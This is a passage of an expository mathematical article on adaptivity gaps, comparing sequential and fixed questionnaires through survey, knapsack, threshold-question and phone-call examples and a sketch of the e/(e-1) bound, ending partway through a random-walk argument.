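# Adaptivity gaps: how much sequential questionnaires gain over questionnaires fixed in advance

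## What is an adaptivity gap?

An adaptivity gap is the ratio between the best result a questioner can reach by choosing each question based on the answers so far and the best result they can reach by fixing every question in advance. The concept comes from the mathematics of optimisation under uncertainty, where the unknown outcome may be that of a job on a machine, a sensor in a field or a medical test. It also applies to surveys, because each answer is unknown until a respondent gives it.

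### The same survey as a list and as a tree

Suppose a town has money for one project and wants to learn whether each resident would most like it spent on buses, cycle lanes, the library or the museum. A quarter of the residents favour each. The town can choose from three questions, which residents answer truthfully.

| First choice | Transport or culture? | Are buses your first choice? | Is the library your first choice? |
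|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | transport | yes | no |
| Cycle lanes | transport | no | no |
| Library | culture | no | yes |
| Museum | culture | no | no |

The town can afford to put two questions to each resident. As a list, the survey might read:

1. Would you spend the money on transport or on culture?
2. Are buses your first choice?

These answers identify the supporters of buses and of cycle lanes, but they leave the library and the museum equally likely for the other residents, so the town has to guess which of the two each resident supports. It names the right project for three residents in four. The other two possible pairs of questions do equally well.

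As a tree, the survey starts with the same question and then branches:

- Would you spend the money on transport or on culture?
  - If transport: are buses your first choice?
  - If culture: is the library your first choice?

Each resident still answers two questions, and now the town names the right project every time. The ratio is 1 to 3/4, or 4/3.

The tree is harder to run. Nobody can choose a resident's next question until the previous answer arrives, which takes a moment on a screen but requires another mailing by post. Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan, in *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, say that adaptive solutions can take a long time because of this wait for feedback. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, note that in some applications a decision-maker cannot observe earlier outcomes accurately.

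A sequential questionnaire that asks each respondent 20 yes/no questions can form a tree with over a million question nodes, so the questioner must either store a very large tree or compute the next question while the respondent waits. In *Stochastic Knapsack*, Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) mention the storage and note that adaptive queries can't all run in parallel. They add that many queries are themselves costly, such as medical tests and repeated prompts to a language model.

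A list also gives all respondents the same questions, so the town can count the "yes" answers to any question over the whole sample. The tree asks about buses only if someone chose transport. This loses no information here, because someone who prefers culture cannot have buses as a first choice. In a survey where one answer only makes another likely, the town would have to estimate the missing answers with a statistical model, and which answers were missing would depend on what people had said earlier. But the list wastes questions by asking half the residents about buses after they have already ruled buses out.

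A questionnaire can also be partly adaptive. A *round* is a batch of questions that the questioner chooses before seeing the answer to any of them. A fixed questionnaire has one round, and a fully adaptive one has a round for each question.

### Types, policies and objectives

The *respondent type* is the unknown preference that the questionnaire is meant to identify. In the town's survey it is one of four projects, but in other surveys it might be a vector of weights on several goods. The *prior* is the probability of each type before any answer, and the *posterior* is the probability after an answer, calculated by Bayes' rule. If a resident says "transport", the town's prior of 1/4 on each project becomes a posterior of 1/2 on buses and 1/2 on cycle lanes.

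A *policy* is a rule that uses the answers so far to choose the next question or stop. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, write $\psi$ for the answers so far and $\pi$ for the policy, which they draw as a decision tree. A *fixed questionnaire* is a set of questions chosen before any answers are known. Much of the literature calls it a non-adaptive policy or a static design.

The *budget* $k$ is the largest number of questions that any respondent may get. Some results allow more general rules about which sequences of questions are permitted. *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* (Bradac, Singla and Zuzic, 2019) uses *prefix-closed constraints*, under which the questioner may stop any permitted sequence early. Examples include a budget and a precedence rule, such as allowing a question about a second job only after a question about the first.

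The *objective* $f(S,\phi)$ is the value of having asked the set of questions $S$ when $\phi$ is the respondent's full list of answers, including answers to questions not asked. For the town, it is the probability that the best guess is right, given the answers to $S$. Another common objective is information gain, which is the reduction in entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty about the type and equals $-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$ bits. The town starts with 2 bits of uncertainty; the list removes 1.5 on average and the tree removes both. Averaging $f$ over the prior gives the expected value $F(S)$ of a fixed set and the expected value $f_{\text{avg}}(\pi)$ of a policy.

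### Diminishing returns, with and without answers

Most theorems about the gap need the objective to show diminishing returns. Take a function that counts how many topics a set of questions covers. Question A covers housing and schools, B covers schools and health, and C covers health alone. The values are:

| Set | ∅ | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
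| Topics covered | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Adding a question never lowers the count, which makes the function *monotone*. Question B adds 2 topics to the empty set, 1 to the set with A in it, and none to the set with A and C. Increments that shrink in this way make the function *submodular*. In symbols, for all sets $S \subseteq T$ and every question $q$ outside $T$,

$$f(S\cup\{q\})-f(S)\;\ge\;f(T\cup\{q\})-f(T).$$

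Two questions that are each worth 0 alone but 1 together would break the rule, because each would add 0 if asked first and 1 if asked after the other.

This definition looks only at which questions are in the set. An adaptive policy also sees the answers, so Golovin and Krause proposed a version that takes them into account. Let $\Delta(q\mid\psi)$ be the expected gain from asking $q$ when the answers so far are $\psi$:

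$$\Delta(q\mid\psi)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(\mathrm{dom}(\psi)\cup\{q\},\Phi)-f(\mathrm{dom}(\psi),\Phi)\;\big|\;\Phi\sim\psi\big].$$

Here $\mathrm{dom}(\psi)$ is the set of questions already asked, $\Phi$ is the respondent's random full list of answers, and $\Phi\sim\psi$ means that this list agrees with the answers so far. The objective is *adaptive submodular* if

$$\Delta(q\mid\psi)\;\ge\;\Delta(q\mid\psi')\quad\text{whenever }\psi\subseteq\psi'\text{ and }q\notin\mathrm{dom}(\psi').$$

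In words, the expected gain of a question never rises as more answers come in.

The town's survey is submodular for fixed sets but not adaptive submodular. On average, each question adds exactly 1/4 to the town's chance of being right, whatever else is in the set, so $F$ is monotone and (just) submodular. But the gain from the question about buses depends on the resident's earlier answer. After "transport", it lifts the chance from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1/2, while after "culture" it adds nothing. The tree does better than the list because it asks about buses only where the gain has risen. Golovin and Krause also stress that adaptive submodularity depends on the prior, so the same objective can have the property under one distribution of answers and not under another.

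### The value form and the cost form

With the same budget for both kinds of questionnaire, the *value form* of the adaptivity gap is

$$\mathrm{GAP}_{\text{value}}=\sup_{I}\;\frac{\max_{\pi} f_{\text{avg}}(\pi)}{\max_{|S|\le k}F(S)}.$$

The supremum runs over all instances $I$ in a class of problems. An instance consists of a bank of questions, a prior, an objective and a budget.

Sometimes the questioner has a goal to reach and wants to reach it cheaply. The *cost form* then divides expected costs, with the fixed questionnaire on top:

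$$\mathrm{GAP}_{\text{cost}}=\sup_{I}\;\frac{\min_{\sigma}\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}(\sigma)]}{\min_{\pi}\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}(\pi)]}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is an order of the questions. In *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity*, Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna (2018) let the questioner ask the questions in this order and stop on reaching the goal, so the answers affect when the questioner stops but not which question comes next. They point out that if the stopping point also had to be fixed in advance, the questioner would in general need to include every question to be certain of reaching the goal.

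Suppose the town wants to be certain of each resident's first choice. The tree takes 2 questions. The best fixed order starts with the question about buses or the one about the library. If residents are asked about buses, then about the library, and then whether they prefer transport or culture, supporters of buses finish after one question, supporters of the library after two and everyone else after three. The average is 2.25 questions, so the ratio is 2.25/2 = 1.125. Without early stopping, everyone answers all three questions, and the ratio is 3/2 = 1.5.

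### Where the notion came from

Dean, Goemans and Vondrák introduced the adaptivity gap for a packing problem in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (2008; first presented at a conference in 2004). A knapsack has capacity 1, and each item has a known value and a random size. The packer learns an item's size only when putting it in. If an item overflows the knapsack, it adds no value and the packing stops.

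One of their instances has three items, each worth 1. Item 1 has size 0.2 or 0.6 with equal chances, item 2 always has size 0.8, and item 3 has size 0.4 or 0.9 with equal chances. The best fixed order is 1, 2, 3, with an expected value of 1.5. The best adaptive policy also starts with item 1, then takes item 2 if item 1 had size 0.2 and item 3 if it had size 0.6. Its expected value is 1.75, which is 7/6 times that of the best fixed order.

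Dean and colleagues remarked that the gap did not seem to have received explicit attention before. In 2006 Goemans and Vondrák studied covering problems, where the cost form of the gap applies. Asadpour, Nazerzadeh and Saberi published preliminary results on submodular objectives in 2008, and the abstract of their 2009 text, *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, gives the gap as $e/(e-1)$, about 1.58. That figure assumes independent outcomes. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh note that the gap can be unbounded when one outcome predicts another.

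### A worst case, and best against best

The value form and the cost form are both at least 1, because a fixed questionnaire is a policy that ignores the answers. The best policy is therefore at least as good as the best fixed questionnaire.

Because the gap is a supremum, it describes the worst case. For the knapsack problem, Dean and colleagues proved that the gap is at most 4, though the worst instance they gave had a ratio close to 5/4. Barak and Talgam-Cohen have since found instances with a ratio of about 1.37. The true gap therefore lies between about 1.37 and 4, and an ordinary instance may have a ratio well below either number. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) instead defines the gap for a single objective and a single probability distribution, and the town's 4/3 is a gap in that narrower sense.

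Both values in the ratio are optima, and Dean and colleagues say that the definition makes "no reference to computational efficiency". They measure an algorithm's performance separately, by dividing the adaptive optimum by what the algorithm achieves. It is easy to confuse these two measures when comparing one adaptive method with one fixed survey and reporting the difference.

The town example shows how far off such a comparison can be. A greedy policy always asks the question with the largest expected gain. All three questions tie at the start, so suppose the policy asks about buses first. A "yes" identifies the project. A "no" leaves three projects equally likely, and the town is then right with probability $\tfrac23$ whichever question comes next. The policy is therefore right with probability $\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac34$, no better than the list. Comparing this policy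 with the list would suggest that adapting gains nothing, although the best tree beats the best list by a third.

### What a small gap licenses

Dean and colleagues doubt that one can always write down an optimal adaptive policy in a reasonable amount of space. They describe a knapsack instance with $n$ items whose optimal decision tree has at least $\binom{n}{n/2}$ leaves, or 184,756 for 20 items. A fixed set is much easier to handle because, as Bradac and colleagues note, one can store it as a plain set, find a good one for many kinds of objective, and carry out all its queries in parallel.

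If the gap is small, a good fixed set can stand in for the policy that nobody can compute. Let $S^*$ be the best fixed set, and suppose an algorithm finds a set $S$ that is an $\alpha$-approximation, meaning $F(S)\ge F(S^*)/\alpha$. By the definition of the gap, $F(S^*)$ is at least the best adaptive value divided by $\mathrm{GAP}_{\text{value}}$. Putting the two inequalities together,

$$F(S)\;\ge\;\frac{F(S^*)}{\alpha}\;\ge\;\frac{\max_\pi f_{\text{avg}}(\pi)}{\alpha\cdot\mathrm{GAP}_{\text{value}}}.$$

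If a fixed questionnaire is within a factor of $\alpha$ of the best fixed one, it loses at most a factor of $\alpha$ times the adaptivity gap compared with the best adaptive policy. With $\alpha=1.25$ and a gap of 1.6, the product is 2, so the questionnaire keeps at least half the value of the best adaptive policy. The questioner can know this without computing that policy. The same multiplication works when the goal is to minimize cost.

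A usable $\alpha$ is often available. When $F$ is monotone and submodular and $F(\emptyset)=0$, greedy selection, which picks questions one at a time without seeing any answers, reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best fixed value. This classical result, which Golovin and Krause build on, makes $\alpha$ about 1.58. The adaptivity gap is harder to bound, and a bound holds only for the class of problems covered by its proof. The bound for independent outcomes does not apply to the town because its answers predict one another, even though the town's ratio of 4/3 happens to be below 1.58.

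Adaptive questioning is not always hard to do well. Golovin and Krause prove that if $f$ is adaptive submodular and the expected gain of a question is never negative, the greedy *adaptive* policy also achieves at least $1-1/e$ of the best adaptive value. In such cases, the reasons to use a fixed list are that adapting requires waiting for answers and computing between them, and that the questioner may want to ask everyone the same questions.

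## Why does the gap depend on what is being counted?

In the town's survey, the ratio was 4/3 for correct guesses but only 1.125 for the number of questions needed for certainty, with the same residents and the same three questions. Such ratios can differ much more when a survey has more questions to choose from.

### One price limit, several ways to count

Suppose the town now wants to know the most each resident would pay for an annual bus pass. Each resident's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between £0 and £160. The town can only ask questions of the form "Would you pay more than £X?", which residents answer truthfully.

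Suppose the town first counts the questions it needs to place a limit in the right £10 band. There are 16 bands, and so 16 respondent types, with 15 boundaries between them. An adaptive policy asks about £80 first, then about £40 or £120 depending on the answer. Each question halves the number of possible bands, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1, so four questions are enough. Three would be too few because three yes/no answers have only eight possible combinations.

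A fixed questionnaire must ask about all 15 boundaries. If the town leaves out £70, residents with limits of £65 and £75 will give the same answers to every other question. The ratio of fixed to sequential questions is 15/4, or 3.75.

That figure makes everyone answer the whole list. In the cost form, the town can stop once it knows the band. After $k$ questions the scale is in $k+1$ pieces, and these can't all be single bands until $k$ reaches 15. So before then at most $k$ bands are settled, and at least $16-k$ residents in every 16 have to carry on. Adding up these shares for $k=0$ to 14 gives the lowest possible average number of questions:

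$$\frac{16+15+\cdots+2}{16}=\frac{135}{16}\approx 8.44.$$

The town gets this average by asking about £10, then £20, and so on until the resident says "no". The ratio drops from 3.75 to 2.11, although the town still asks the same questions.

Now suppose the town counts bits of information and the limit is a point on a continuous scale. A yes/no answer gives at most 1 bit. An adaptive policy gets the full bit every time by cutting the remaining range in half, so it gains $k$ bits from $k$ questions. A fixed questionnaire with $k$ questions cuts the scale into $k+1$ pieces. Its expected information gain is the entropy of the pieces' shares of the scale, which reaches its maximum of $\log_2(k+1)$ bits when the pieces are equal.

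A third possibility is to count how much of the prior probability the answers rule out. A resident whose limit lies in piece $i$, which has probability $p_i$, leaves the town with a share $p_i$ of the scale still possible. The expected share left is therefore $\sum_i p_i^2$, which is smallest when the pieces are equal. A fixed questionnaire makes at most $k+1$ pieces and a tree makes at most $2^k$, so the best expected shares ruled out are

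$$1-\frac{1}{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}\quad\text{(fixed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-2^{-k}\quad\text{(adaptive)}.$$

| Questions $k$ | Bits, adaptive | Bits, fixed | Ratio | Share ruled out, adaptive | Share ruled out, fixed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.32 | 1.72 | 0.938 | 0.800 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.46 | 2.89 | 0.999 | 0.909 | 1.10 |

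As questions are added, the ratio for bits grows without limit, while the ratio for probability ruled out peaks at about 1.17 with four questions and then falls back towards 1. It falls because both kinds of questionnaire come close to ruling out the whole scale.

Although the ratio in the last row is small, the adaptive policy narrows a resident's limit to a range of about 16p after ten questions, while the fixed questionnaire leaves a range of about £14.50. The share left by the fixed questionnaire is $2^{10}/11$, or about 93, times the share left by the adaptive policy, whereas dividing the shares ruled out gave 1.10. The 1.10 figure is more useful if the town only wants a rough idea of what people would pay, and the 93 figure is more useful if the town loses money for every pound by which it misjudges a limit.

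### If the town could ask anything

So far the town could only ask whether a limit lay above some price. Suppose it may put any yes/no question at all. It numbers the bands from 0 (£0 to £10) to 15 (£150 to £160), writes each number with four binary digits, and asks one question about each digit:

1. Is your limit above £80?
2. Is it between £40 and £80, or above £120?
3. Is it in one of the ranges £20–40, £60–80, £100–120 or £140–160?
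4. Is it in one of the ranges £10–20, £30–40, £50–60, £70–80, £90–100, £110–120, £130–140 or £150–160?

Four fixed questions now identify all 16 bands, so adapting gains nothing. Lecomte, Ódor and Thiran (2020), in *The power of adaptivity in source identification with time queries on the path*, use this construction to explain that binary search is much faster than a fixed search along a line because the searcher may only ask whether the target is to the left or right.

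The same method turns any tree that asks each respondent $k$ questions into $k$ fixed questions of the form "Would your third answer in this tree be yes?". Each is a yes/no question about the respondent's type, and together the answers show exactly where in the tree the respondent would have ended up. If respondents are truthful and the questioner may ask anything, the gap in the value form is therefore 1, whether the questioner counts bits, correct guesses or probability ruled out. If answers are noisy, the gap can differ from 1.

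But people can't sensibly answer a question like the fourth one above. They would have to work out their limit to within £10 and then find it in a list of ranges, and anyone who can do that could state the limit itself. A question about a single price only requires people to decide whether they would buy at that price.

In other surveys the extra questions are ordinary. The town could have eliminated the gap in its first survey by asking "Is your first choice either buses or the library?" together with "Transport or culture?". The two answers identify which of the four projects is a person's first choice, and neither question is hard to answer. The gap of 4/3 arose because the town's bank of questions didn't include the one about buses and the library.

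Restricting which questions can be asked lengthens a fixed questionnaire far more than an adaptive one. There are 32,767 ways to split 16 bands into two groups, and only 15 of them correspond to a price threshold. An adaptive policy limited to those 15 still needs four questions, but a fixed questionnaire needs 15 instead of four. The adaptive policy also does well for other priors. *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016) reports that threshold questions alone can identify a type with an average of at most $H+2$ questions, where $H$ is the entropy of the prior in bits. No strategy can average fewer than $H$, even if it can use any split.

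The extra two questions are sometimes unavoidable. Suppose nearly everyone is in the middle of three price bands. The entropy is close to 0, but the town needs two threshold questions to confirm that someone is in the middle band. Asking "Is your limit in the middle band?" would usually be enough. Dagan and colleagues prove that adding questions about single types, such as this one, lowers the bound to $H+1$, the same guarantee as when the questioner may ask anything.

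The gap also depends on the form of the answers. If residents could state their limits exactly, one open question would be enough and there would be nothing to adapt. Lecomte and colleagues study imprecise numerical answers. In their model, a disease starts at one of $n$ people in a line and spreads along it. The questioner knows when it started and can ask people when they caught it. If the disease always takes the same time to pass from one person to the next, asking the person at one end locates the source. If the times vary at random by a fixed amount, a questionnaire set in advance has to ask a number of people that grows in proportion to $n$, while an adaptive one needs only of the order of $\log\log n$ questions. Errors build up with distance, so the adaptive questioner can use a rough first answer to choose someone closer to the source, whose answer locates it more precisely.

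### Choosing the next question or just stopping

In the examples so far the types were equally likely. Suppose instead that half the residents favour buses, a quarter cycle lanes, an eighth the library and an eighth the museum. The town asks "Are buses your first choice?", then the same about cycle lanes, then about the library, and stops as soon as it knows the answer. Supporters of buses answer one question, supporters of cycle lanes two, and everyone else three. The average is

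$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 2+\tfrac14\cdot 3=1.75.$$

The adaptive average of 1.75 questions equals the entropy of the prior, so no strategy can do better. Dagan and colleagues note that the best average equals the entropy only when all the probabilities are powers of 1/2, as they are here. A fixed questionnaire that everyone completes needs two questions, so adapting saves an eighth of the questions on average, even though the town may ask any question.

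But the town went through the projects in a fixed order and used the answers only to decide when to stop. So in the cost form, the numerator and denominator are both 1.75, and the gap is 1.

This also holds for other priors. A Huffman code gives each type a string of binary digits, with short strings for likely types, and no string is the beginning of another. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) describes the standard strategy of asking for the string's digits in order. This order is fixed in advance, and the questioner can stop when the string is complete. Since a Huffman code gives the lowest possible average number of questions, choosing questions adaptively can't improve on it.

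The rule for finishing also affects the count. The same paper points out that a real game of Twenty Questions ends only when someone says "yes". After three "no" answers, the town already knows that a resident prefers the museum, but the rules of the game would still require it to ask about the museum. For this order of questions, the extra question raises the average from 1.75 to 1.875.

### A gap that grows with the number of questions

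Golovin and Krause turn the threshold example into a theorem about cost. They take $n$ threshold questions and $n+1$ equally likely types, and they measure a policy by its *min-sum cost*:

$$c_\Sigma(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(Q-u(\pi,t)\big).$$

Here $u(\pi,t)$ is the expected value after $t$ questions and $Q$ is the expected value of asking everything. Each step adds to the cost whatever value the policy has not yet obtained, so the cost is higher when the policy reaches the full value late. Their Theorem 25 shows that the adaptivity gap for this cost is at least on the order of $n/\log n$, "even for adaptive submodular functions".

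The proof takes any fixed order and looks at its first $n/4$ questions. To identify a type, the questioner must have asked at least one of the two questions on either side of the threshold. The chance that the first $n/4$ questions include the one just below it is at most $\frac{n/4}{n+1}$, and the same goes for the one just above. The chance that they include either is therefore at most

$$\frac{n}{2(n+1)}\;\le\;\frac12 .$$

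So at least half of the respondents are still unidentified at each of the first $n/4$ steps. If we count the steps before each respondent is identified, the fixed order therefore takes at least $n/8$ on average. Binary search takes about $\log_2 n$, so the ratio is at least about $n/(8\log_2 n)$.

Counted this way, the min-sum cost is the expected number of questions before identification. The sum that gave 8.44 for 16 types gives 512.5 for 1,024 types, compared with 10 for binary search, a ratio of about 51.

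There is a difficulty with the words "adaptive submodular", though. The objective that Golovin and Krause prove to be adaptive submodular for this example is the probability ruled out. Suppose a question would divide the remaining probability into parts $a$ and $b$. It rules out $b$ with probability $a/(a+b)$ and $a$ with probability $b/(a+b)$, so its expected gain is

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

Further answers can only shrink $a$ and $b$, which never raises the gain. The question about £80 rules out 1/2 on average if it is asked first, but only 1/3 if the town already knows that the limit is above £40.

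In the proof, however, the full amount counts until the type is identified, and narrowing the range does not reduce it. An objective worth 1 on identification and 0 before it isn't adaptive submodular, because a question can add more when it is asked later. For example, the question about £80 identifies nobody's band if the town asks it first, but it can if the town asks it last.

Giving partial credit shrinks the gap. After $t$ evenly spread questions, only about $1/(t+1)$ of the probability remains, and the sum of these amounts grows like $\log n$. With 1,024 types, a fixed order that asks about the midpoint of the scale, then the quarter points, then the eighths, and so on has a min-sum cost of 7.0, while binary search has 1.99. The ratio is therefore at most 3.5, compared with 51 before. The argument establishes a gap of order $n/\log n$ for identifying the type with certainty, as Golovin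 and Krause also state, but not for the min-sum cost when the objective is probability ruled out.

An adaptivity gap therefore means little unless the objective and the permitted questions are specified. An adaptive submodular objective can still have a very large gap, even in the value form, where the threshold example gave at most 1.17 for probability ruled out. Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019) give an example in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*. In a version with ten bags, the bags hold 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 items, with the 1,023 items assigned at random. The questioner may pick ten items and scores a point for each different bag they come from. Picking an item reveals everything else in its bag.

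An adaptive questioner avoids the bags already revealed and scores 10. A fixed choice of ten items lands mostly in the few largest bags and scores about 3.7 on average, whichever ten items it contains. With $k$ bags and $k$ picks, the adaptive score is $k$ while the fixed score grows only like $\log k$, so the ratio is unbounded. The objective is still adaptive submodular, because an item is worth one point until its bag is revealed and nothing afterwards. Adaptivity helps so much here because each pick gives information about items not yet picked.

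## How large can the gap be when the answers are independent?

In the bag example, each pick revealed something about the items not yet picked. When the answers are independent, earlier answers reveal nothing about later ones, but an adaptive policy can still use them to track how much it has obtained and skip questions that have become pointless. If the objective also has diminishing returns, the gap is at most $e/(e-1)$, about 1.58, under a budget, and at most 2 under much more general rules.

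The model of Asadpour and colleagues has a bank of $n$ questions. The answer to question $i$ is a non-negative number drawn from a known distribution, independently of the other answers, and a question that nobody asks counts as 0. The objective $f$ is monotone and submodular in these numbers. Take two lists of answers, $x$ and $y$. Let the list $h$ contain the higher of the two numbers for each question, and let $\ell$ contain the lower. Submodularity now means

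$$f(x)+f(y)\;\ge\;f(h)+f(\ell).$$

The permitted sets of questions form a *matroid*. This means that every subset of a permitted set is permitted, and that if one permitted set is larger than another, some question from the larger set can be added to the smaller one to give another permitted set. A limit of $k$ questions gives a matroid, and so does the rule "at most one question from each section", but a limit on total time usually doesn't. A one-hour interview has room for one 60-minute question or two 30-minute ones, but neither short question can be added to the long one.

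### A hundred calls about ten services

Suppose the town wants a first-hand account of each of ten services, such as home care and the night bus. It has a list of 100 residents to phone for each service, but time for only 100 calls in total. Each call produces a usable account with probability 1/10, independently of the other calls. The value is the number of services with at least one usable account. Asadpour and colleagues use a larger version of this example to show that their bound is tight.

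If a fixed plan makes $k_i$ calls about service $i$, it covers that service with probability $1-0.9^{k_i}$. The first call adds 0.1 to this probability and the tenth adds only 0.039. Since each further call adds less, the best plan spreads the calls evenly, ten to a service, and covers on average

$$10\,(1-0.9^{10})\approx 6.51\text{ services}.$$

An adaptive policy phones about one service until it gets an account, then moves on to the next. Until all ten services are covered, every call has a 1/10 chance of adding one, which is the highest chance any call can have, so this policy is optimal. The number of services it covers is the number of successes in 100 independent tries, capped at 10. It covers 8.81 services on average, which is 1.35 times the value of the fixed plan.

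The difference comes from wasted calls. Under the fixed plan, about 35 of the 100 calls concern a service that an earlier call covered. The adaptive policy has only about 12 calls left over on average, and only after it has covered everything.

The ratio rises if the town has $m$ services, $m^2$ calls and a success rate of $1/m$:

| Services $m$ | Calls | Share covered, adaptive | Share covered, fixed | Ratio |
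|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.881 | 0.651 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.960 | 0.634 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.987 | 0.632 | 1.56 |
| limit | | 1 | $1-1/e\approx 0.632$ | 1.58 |

The adaptive policy averages $m$ successes, and random variation causes a shortfall of order $\sqrt m$, which becomes negligible relative to $m$ as $m$ grows. The fixed plan misses each service with probability $(1-1/m)^m$, which tends to $1/e$.

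### Why the ratio cannot exceed e/(e−1)

To prove that no example does worse, Asadpour and colleagues compare both kinds of questionnaire with quantities that are easier to analyze. The phone calls can illustrate each step.

**An upper bound on the adaptive value.** Let $y_i$ be the probability that the best adaptive policy asks question $i$. The policy decides whether to ask the question before it sees the answer, and the earlier answers give no information about it because the answers are independent. So the probability that the policy asks question $i$ and receives the answer $x$ is $y_i$ times the ordinary probability of $x$. Let $f^+(y)$ be the highest expected value among all joint distributions of questions asked and answers received that satisfy this condition for each question, whether or not a real policy could produce them. The policy's own distribution is one of these, so the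 adaptive value is at most $f^+(y)$.

Suppose the adaptive policy for the phone calls picks services and residents in random order and always uses all 100 calls. It makes each of the 1,000 possible calls with probability 1/10, and the probability that a given call is both made and successful is 1/100. The definition of $f^+$ allows these successes to be arranged so that every service gets exactly one, so $f^+(y)=10$, while the best real policy achieves 8.81.

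**A fixed list chosen at random.** Suppose we put each question on a list with probability $y_i$, independently of the others, and ask the whole list. Let $F(y)$ be the expected value. This *fractional* policy ignores the answers and may exceed the budget by chance. In the phone call example, each of a service's 100 possible calls both takes place and succeeds with probability 1/100, so $F(y)=10(1-0.99^{100})\approx 6.34$.

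To relate $F(y)$ to $f^+(y)$, the proof introduces an imaginary process that runs from time 0 to time 1. Each question $i$ has a clock that rings at random moments, on average $y_i$ times per unit of time, and a recorded answer that starts at 0. Each time the clock rings, the process draws a fresh answer to the question and records it if it is higher than the recorded one.

This process's final value is at most $F(y)$. Let $G_i(x)$ be the probability that an answer to question $i$ is at most $x$. The recorded answer at time 1 is at most $x$ with probability $e^{-y_i(1-G_i(x))}$, compared with $1-y_i(1-G_i(x))$ for the randomly chosen list. Since $e^{-z}\ge 1-z$ for every $z$, the list is at least as likely to exceed any given level. Repeated rings can improve a record, but this gain is no larger than the loss from the chance that a clock never rings.

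The process also gains value quickly. Suppose the recorded answers at some moment are $\theta$, and take any outcome $\Theta$ that the distribution behind $f^+(y)$ might produce. Because $f$ is monotone and submodular,

$$f(\Theta)\;\le\;f(\theta)+\sum_i\big[f(\theta\text{ with entry }i\text{ raised to }\Theta_i)-f(\theta)\big],$$

where an entry stays as it is if $\Theta_i$ is lower. Average both sides over the distribution. The answer $x$ to question $i$ appears with probability $y_i$ times its ordinary probability, and this gives

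$$f^+(y)\;\le\;f(\theta)+\sum_i y_i\big(\mathbb{E}[f(\theta^{\uparrow i})]-f(\theta)\big),$$

where $\theta^{\uparrow i}$ is the record after clock $i$ has rung. The sum on the right is exactly the rate at which the expected value is rising. If $v(t)$ is the expected value at time $t$, then

$$v'(t)\;\ge\;f^+(y)-v(t),\qquad\text{and so}\qquad v(1)\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)f^+(y).$$

The process's distance to $f^+(y)$ shrinks at a rate at least equal to the distance that remains, so after one unit of time at most $1/e$ of the initial distance is left. In the phone call example, exactly $1/e$ is left. Successes for each service arrive at rate 1, so the process covers each service with probability $1-1/e$ by time 1, and $v(1)=6.32$.

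**Rounding.** The last step turns the randomly chosen list into an ordinary permitted set. With a budget, it takes two questions whose probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1 and shifts probability from one to the other, keeping the total fixed. Submodularity makes $F$ convex along this line, so $F$ is highest at one of the two ends, where at least one of the questions has probability 0 or 1. Moving to that end and repeating the process settles every question without lowering the value. Asadpour and colleagues use a procedure by Călinescu and co-authors that does the same for any matroid. For the phone calls, rounding raises the value from 6.34 to 6.51, the value of the even plan.

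Together the steps give, for some permitted set $S$,

$$\text{best adaptive value}\;\le\;f^+(y)\;\le\;\frac{e}{e-1}\,F(y)\;\le\;\frac{e}{e-1}\,F(S).$$

The proof shows that a good fixed list exists, but it starts from the probabilities $y_i$ of a policy that may be infeasible to compute. Asadpour and colleagues therefore also give an algorithm that imitates the clocks in small steps. At each step, it estimates from samples how much each question would add, then raises the probabilities of the questions in the permitted set with the largest total estimated gain. For any $\varepsilon>0$, the algorithm finds in polynomial time a fixed list that achieves a fraction $1-1/e-\varepsilon$ of the best adaptive value.

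This is better than the general rule of multiplying the approximation factor by the gap. That rule would give $1.58\times1.58\approx 2.5$, a guarantee of only 40% of the adaptive value. The algorithm guarantees about 63% because its guarantee is relative to the upper bound on the adaptive value. Under a matroid that isn't a simple budget, the greedy adaptive policy has a guarantee of only one half. The fixed list therefore has the better guarantee there, but both figures are worst cases and are little help in predicting which would do better in a particular survey.

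### Rules about the order of questions

Many surveys have prefix-closed rules that are not matroids, such as a precedence rule for follow-up questions or a limit on how far a door-to-door interviewer can walk. The proof with the clocks doesn't extend to these rules, because it needs probabilities that can be rounded to a permitted set without loss, and nobody knows a good linear description of the permitted routes when their length is limited.

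Gupta, Nagarajan and Singla (2016), in *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing*, instead work directly with the decision tree and turn it into a fixed questionnaire by a *random walk*. They start at the first question without asking it, draw a simulated answer from the known distribution, follow the corresponding branch, and repeat until the tree ends. They then put every question on that path to the respondent, whatever the real answers are. The rules permit this path because the tree could have used the same sequence. At least one path has an expected value no lower than the average over the random paths.

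The simulated and real answers will usually differ. The walk may leave a topic because of a simulated success when the respondent has in fact said nothing useful, and from then on it follows a part of the tree designed for a different situation. In the phone example, the walk stays with a service until its first simulated success. The chance that the real calls include a success by then is

$$\frac{0.1}{1-0.9^2}\approx 0.526.$$

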